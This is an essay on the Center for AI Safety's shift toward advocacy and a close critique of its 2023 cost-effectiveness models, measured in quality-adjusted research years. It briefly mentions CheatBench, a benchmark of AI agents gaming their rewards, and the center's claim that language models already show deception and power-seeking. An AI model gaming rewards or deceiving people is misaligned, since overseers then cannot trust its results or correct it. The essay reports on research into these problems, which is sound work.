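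In its 2022 job notice, the Center for AI Safety described its mission as promoting safety in the machine learning community. By the end of 2023, it described its work as research, field-building and advocacy, and said that safety required regulation as well as research. It had advised the British and American governments and the company xAI, and counted more than 50 major media engagements, not including those about the statement. In an interview reported in Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn*, Hendrycks presented the statement as only a first step. The center's political affiliate later sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large AI models.

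ChatGPT's release explains the timing well, and the February talk explains why an organization devoted to academic research would also want regulation. Hendrycks now thought that competition mattered more than any technical problem, so better research could not be enough. This was partly a change of emphasis, since he and Woodside had written about safety culture and competition in 2022, but back then they were asking for more researchers, not new laws.

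The center kept doing research as it took up advocacy. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety still calls itself a "research and field-building nonprofit", and lists advocating for safety standards as part of its mission. It divides its research into technical and conceptual work. The technical papers include CheatBench, a September 2026 benchmark of how AI agents game their rewards, which would have fit the 2021 agenda. The conceptual papers include *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks wrote in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. A paper like that is meant at least as much for governments as for other researchers, so more of the center's work is probably now about policy than its own categories suggest.

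## July 2023: the center's own estimates of what its programs achieved

On 10 July 2023, six weeks after the extinction statement, the center published estimates of how much its programs for students and researchers had accomplished. It had commissioned the models behind them, with some general guidance from Hendrycks and Zhang. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers the trojan challenge, the workshop and the social at NeurIPS. A companion report, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, covers ML Safety Scholars and three other student programs. The center also published the code and a spreadsheet of the inputs, *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models*. The estimates did not include the compute cluster or the philosophy fellowship, which were probably the center's two most expensive programs.

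### The quality-adjusted research year

The center measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. The name presumably comes from the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to compare medical treatments. One QARY is a year of full-time work by an average research scientist under a list of standard conditions. The center counts any other year of research as more or less than one QARY by multiplying seven factors:

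| Factor | What counts as 1 | Some other values |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 2,000 hours a year | Half-time research counts as 0.5 |
| Type of researcher | A research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, doctoral student 0.1 |
| Ability | The average in machine learning research | An unusually talented researcher 10 |
| Relevance of the topic | Adversarial robustness | Trojans 10, power aversion 100, most other topics close to 0 |
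| Productivity | The person's own peak | Halfway through a doctorate, about 0.5 |
| Time | Research done now | In one year 0.8, in eight years 0.17 |
| Staying in AI | Certain to stay | A 90 percent chance counts as 0.9 |

Some of the factors change over a career, so the center added them up over 60 years. If s is the type of researcher and a is ability, the formula for one person is

$$\text{QARYs} = s \cdot a \int_0^{60} h(t)\, r(t)\, p(t)\, d(t)\, q(t)\; dt$$

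Here h is labor, r relevance, p productivity, d the time discount and q the chance that the person is still in AI, all t years from now. The benefit of a program is the total for its participants minus what they would have produced without it.

A professor of average ability who works on trojans for the next year produces about 10 × 10 × 0.9 = 90 QARYs, where 0.9 is the average discount during the first year. A doctoral student halfway through the degree who does the same produces about 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 QARYs. The weights make the professor's year count 200 times as much as the student's.

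The center measured its programs in QARYs because estimating directly how much each one reduced existential risk would have meant guessing how research lowers that risk. The number of researchers and their topics are easier to check. However, QARYs count only research. They assign no value to the work of a politician or a military leader, so the extinction statement would score only to the extent that it changed what researchers did.

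The published weights also leave out capabilities externalities, which Hendrycks had emphasized the year before. The lowest weight for a topic is zero, so if a program inspired someone to do research that mainly made AI more capable, the model would record no benefit, even though it should record a loss by Hendrycks's own standards.

### A simple example

To introduce the formula, the Center for AI Safety described an imaginary program that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers, each equivalent to an average scientist. Without the program they would spend 60 years on topics with no relevance to safety. With it, each has a 1 percent chance of working on adversarial robustness for those 60 years, which is the same on average as everyone spending 1 percent of their time on it. If nobody leaves the field, everyone stays at peak productivity and future research counts fully, one person contributes

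$$1 \times 1 \times 60 \times 0.01 = 0.6 \text{ QARYs}$$

The whole group contributes 60 QARYs. Dividing by the cost of $0.1 million gives 600 QARYs per $1 million.

This example shows how a program with almost no effect on any individual can still look good. It also shows how much depends on the discount. The center valued research at 20 percent less for every year of delay, and on that basis 60 years of research shrink to

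$$\int_0^{60} 0.8^t\, dt \approx 4.5 \text{ years}$$

The imaginary program would then produce about 4.5 QARYs instead of 60, or 45 per $1 million.

### The estimates

The center compared its programs with two hypothetical grants, which it called baselines. One would pay a talented scientist to work on trojans for a year, and the other would pay a talented doctoral student to do the same for five years.

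| Program | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: one scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: one doctoral student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The center's own summer program scored lower than either grant, so the center wasn't simply choosing numbers that flattered its work. It had already replaced the program with a cheaper course that it expected to be more cost-effective. Of the other student programs, a typical well-funded group at a top university scored 140, and a scholarship for undergraduates doing safety research scored 340. The Atlas Fellowship, a $9 million program for high school students that was only partly about AI safety, scored 4.7. The fellowship's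 main organizers were too busy to discuss the center's inputs, so the center tried to compensate by being optimistic when in doubt.

The social's figure of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million would not hold if someone spent $1 million on socials, because there are only so many conferences and a bigger budget would not bring many more people to each social. The Center for AI Safety pointed this out itself and concluded that an organization with a lot of money should run several kinds of program.

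The center also showed how the QARYs changed as it brought in more of the factors:

| Factors included so far | Social | Workshop | Trojan challenge | ML Safety Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 180 | 340 | 120 | 64 |
| Type of researcher | 400 | 710 | 45 | 90 |
| Ability and relevance | 2,100 | 5,200 | 360 | 340 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and time | 150 | 360 | 26 | 6.4 |

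In the second row, the estimates for the social and the workshop rise because many professors attended, while the estimate for the challenge falls because many of its entrants were engineers. In the last row, the estimates for the three professional programs fall by a factor of about 14, nearly all of it from the discount. The estimate for ML Safety Scholars falls by a factor of about 50, since most undergraduates won't do much research for years. A student halfway through college would finish a doctorate in roughly eight years, and by then the discount has reduced a year of research to a sixth of its value.

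### Why the social did so well

The biggest reason is that the social cost about $15 per person, compared with about $200 for the workshop, $300 for the challenge and half a million dollars for the scientist.

The model counts a professor as ten full-time scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. In an example audience of 20 professors, 10 scientists and 70 doctoral students, the professors would therefore supply 200 of the total of 217 scientists. The model's actual results seem similar. A reader who ran the code reported that it turned about 310 attendees into the equivalent of 680 scientists, or 2.2 each. Professors deserve a high weight because they train students and choose topics for a whole group, but it's far from obvious that one professor is worth ten full-time scientists or a hundred students. If a professor counted as three scientists, the example's total would fall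 from 217 to 77.

The last ingredient is the change in what these people work on. The same reader found that the average relevance of attendees' research was supposed to rise from 0.206 to about 0.257. On the center's scale this is a change of about 0.05, where a complete switch to adversarial robustness from an irrelevant topic would be 1. These figures are enough to reproduce the result approximately:

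$$310 \times 2.2 \times 0.0515 \times 4.5 \approx 158$$

The published estimate is 150, and the difference probably comes from rounding, lower productivity and people leaving AI. Of the four numbers, only the 4.5 follows from a stated principle. The 0.0515 is by far the weakest, because nobody measured what attendees worked on before or after the social.

The figure apparently came from a calculation in the code, 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.6, divided among 400 people. The reader took this to mean that 103 attendees had each gained 0.2. More likely, given how the center says it calculated relevance, an average of 0.2 attendees moved to a topic with a weight of 3 and another 0.2 to one with a weight of 100. If so, about 97 percent of the social's estimated benefit comes from a one-in-five chance that a single attendee permanently took up a topic like power aversion. Without that chance, the estimate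 would drop from 29,000 to roughly 850.

The calculation also implies that attending the social did about eight times as much for safety research, per person, as a summer of nearly full-time study in ML Safety Scholars. The average attendee at the social gained about half a QARY, and anyone who stayed for more than five minutes counted as attending. ML Safety Scholars gained 6.4 QARYs from roughly 100 students, or 0.06 each. The weight for professors and the discount explain how this can happen. The comparison may be right for a few senior researchers, but it is very hard to believe for the average visitor.

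### Changing the assumptions

If the social changed its attendees' research a tenth as much as the center assumed, its benefit would be 15 QARYs instead of 150, and its cost-effectiveness would be about 2,900 QARYs per $1 million instead of 29,000. It would then be slightly less cost-effective than the workshop, if the workshop's estimate stayed the same, but still 17 times as cost-effective as funding the scientist.

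Some of the conclusions would therefore hold despite large errors. If the assumed effect of the social were 170 times too big, the social would still equal the scientist. The margin is about 19 times for the workshop and only a little over 2 for the trojan challenge. A cheap meeting is likely to be worth holding if it has any lasting effect at all, but the model can't be used to tell whether it does, because the center supplied the effect as an input.

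The comparison with the scientist also depends on how long the effects last. The center assumed that the funded scientist would drop trojans when the money ran out, while the participants in its own programs would keep their slightly altered interests for the rest of their careers. This seems backward, because someone who has spent a full year on a subject has colleagues, unfinished papers and a reputation in it, which are all reasons to continue. If the scientist stayed with trojans permanently, the grant would be worth about five times as much after discounting, or roughly 800 QARYs per $1 million. That is twice the figure for the trojan challenge but well below the figures for the workshop and social.

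The estimate for the challenge also relies on an optimistic assumption. The center thought that half of the research by the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered was already about trojans (weight 10) and half was on topics with a weight of 0.1, for an average weight of 5.05. It then assumed that the competition redirected 2 percent of all their research toward trojans. Half of that 2 percent would have been about trojans anyway, so the average rises only to 5.15.

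The weight of 10 for trojan research is also open to doubt, since the winning detectors gave so little insight into how networks work. This may not matter much for trojan research as a whole, but it is a reason to assign a lower value to research done for that competition.

Two hypothetical variants show how much the model's advice depends on its weights. A prize for research on power aversion, with $15,000 less in awards than the trojan challenge, scored 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, about 25 times the challenge's figure, mostly because power aversion has a weight of 100. The other variant, the NeurIPS workshop without $75,000 of its prize money, scored 7,000. It kept 250 of the original 360 QARYs, so the extra $75,000 bought 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million. This is a fairly good argument against large workshop prizes, and it depends less on the weights because both versions use the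 same ones. But it relies on the center's informal guess about how many more people enter when the prizes are bigger.

### The discount rate

The center justified a 20 percent annual discount rate by arguing that research subjects often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers have less competition and more influence over a subject's direction. If interpretability had started a year earlier, it might now have 20 percent more researchers. The center thought even 30 percent was plausible, and that expecting powerful AI to arrive early would push the rate higher still.

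This has some merit, because someone who joined the field in 2023 had far fewer colleagues than a newcomer has now. But early work is more likely to become obsolete, as Hendrycks and Woodside had argued in 2022, and some researchers think the most valuable safety work needs more advanced models. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged this disagreement but answered that language models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking that people could study.

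The discount hardly affects how the social, workshop and challenge compare with each other, since all three were supposed to change research immediately, but it matters a great deal for the choice between students and professionals. At the center's rate, one research year now is worth six research years eight years from now. Someone who thinks research becomes 20 percent more valuable each year would value a research year now at only 0.23 of a research year eight years from now, and so would have much more reason to fund undergraduates.

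### Where the numbers came from

The Center for AI Safety described the models' assumptions as "first-pass guesses" and said most of them followed "a short moment of thought". Its staff asked people with experience of the programs for estimates, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent and to reconcile them with the staff's own views. In some cases they redefined a quantity after someone had estimated it. They presented the results as a starting point for discussion.

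*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* includes some tests of robustness. In one, the center changed the gap between scientists and other researchers by a factor of about three, and in another it changed the cost of labor. The results for the workshop and challenge were fairly stable on a logarithmic scale, which makes a threefold change look small. The results for the social were less stable because its budget was so small that higher wages could use it up before the event began. These tests are useful, but they deal with what the center called its less contentious assumptions. On relevance, the center wrote that two plausible views could produce results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

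One reader asked how the center had estimated the number of people who changed their research because of the workshop and social. The center replied that practitioners had guessed which topics participants pursued before and after, and that it had multiplied those guesses by its own weights. It called this method far from perfect and said it would want to survey participants before and after future programs. It added that the ranking of the programs didn't depend much on these guesses, because the effects on relevance differed by a factor of only about two, while the cost per person differed by a factor of about 20 and the average seniority by about seven.

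The reader was rightly dissatisfied. The estimated effects differ by a factor of two only because the center's guesses do. If the workshop changed a hundred times as many people as the social did, the workshop would come out well ahead. The reader did not object to an organization using its intuitions to make decisions this way, but thought outsiders learned little from the estimates except what those intuitions were. The practitioners had also worked with the programs, and people are seldom the best judges of whether their own events changed anyone's mind.

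One reader couldn't see how a year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 QARYs. The answer was that the center assumed ten times the average ability and a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which makes 100, and that discounting and slightly lower productivity reduced this to 84. Another reader couldn't find the tenfold ability in the code. The person who had worked through the social's calculation noticed that the center had divided the effect among 400 attendees, although the model's expected attendance was only about 310. This would make the estimate of the social's benefit about a fifth too low. These last two questions appear to have gone unanswered.

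One commenter asked which inputs came from evidence, such as feedback surveys, and which from the center's own opinions. This would have been the most useful thing to know, because readers could change the numbers in the spreadsheet and code but couldn't easily tell how much to trust them. The commenter also asked whether the center had changed its programs because of the results. Its later choices are ambiguous. It helped organize socials at four conferences over the next year and a half, which was consistent with the estimates, but it also ran another trojan competition, which was inconsistent with them.

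### Data that could test the model

In a footnote, the Center for AI Safety suggested the right kind of study, one that compares participants' research before and after a program with that of similar people who didn't take part. For the workshop, someone could collect the papers each entrant published in the three years before and the three years after December 2022, and do the same for other NeurIPS authors with similar records. Judges who don't know who took part could then sort the papers by topic. The papers are public, so the study would take little more than the time of a few research assistants.

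Such a study could easily show that the center had been far too pessimistic, for example if a tenth of the entrants had moved into safety. It could not confirm effects as small as the center assumed, such as a rise from 50 to 51 percent in the share of relevant research for the trojan challenge. If each person either works on trojans or doesn't, reliably detecting that change would take about 39,000 people in each group, and the model had only about 210 participants. Following the same people over time would reduce the number needed, but not by nearly enough. The social is even harder to test, because if one event has a one-in-five chance of converting somebody to a very important topic, even a perfect follow-up would usually find no converts.

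Other inputs are much easier to check. A sign-in sheet would show how many professors came to a social, and publication records would show what they already worked on. The center later reported that about 300 researchers attended each of its 2023 socials, so its attendance assumption looks realistic. Interviews could also help identify rare conversions, since someone who changed fields after a conversation at NeurIPS would probably remember it.

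The center does not seem to have published a study of this kind. Its later annual reviews count participants, papers and citations instead. Others have cited the 2023 estimates. An article recommending AI safety charities to donors linked to the report on professionals, and a 2024 advertisement for someone to help start an organization supporting AI safety student groups linked to the one on students.

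Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which evaluates a program where newcomers do research in small teams, is the closest outside comparison. When a reader pointed out the center's models, Holton, who carried out the assessment, made a quick conversion. If a new safety researcher costs $30,000 and goes on to produce 10 QARYs, the camp yields about 333 QARYs per $1 million. Holton thought this was similar to the center's estimate for ML Safety Scholars, but that estimate was 19, and 333 is much closer to the 340 for undergraduate scholarships. The assumed 10 QARYs are also generous by the center's standards, because at a 20 percent discount an average scientist's whole career in adversarial robustness is worth at most 4.5. Holton hoped to repeat the assessment on a single large camp, where all participants would have had the same selection process and format.
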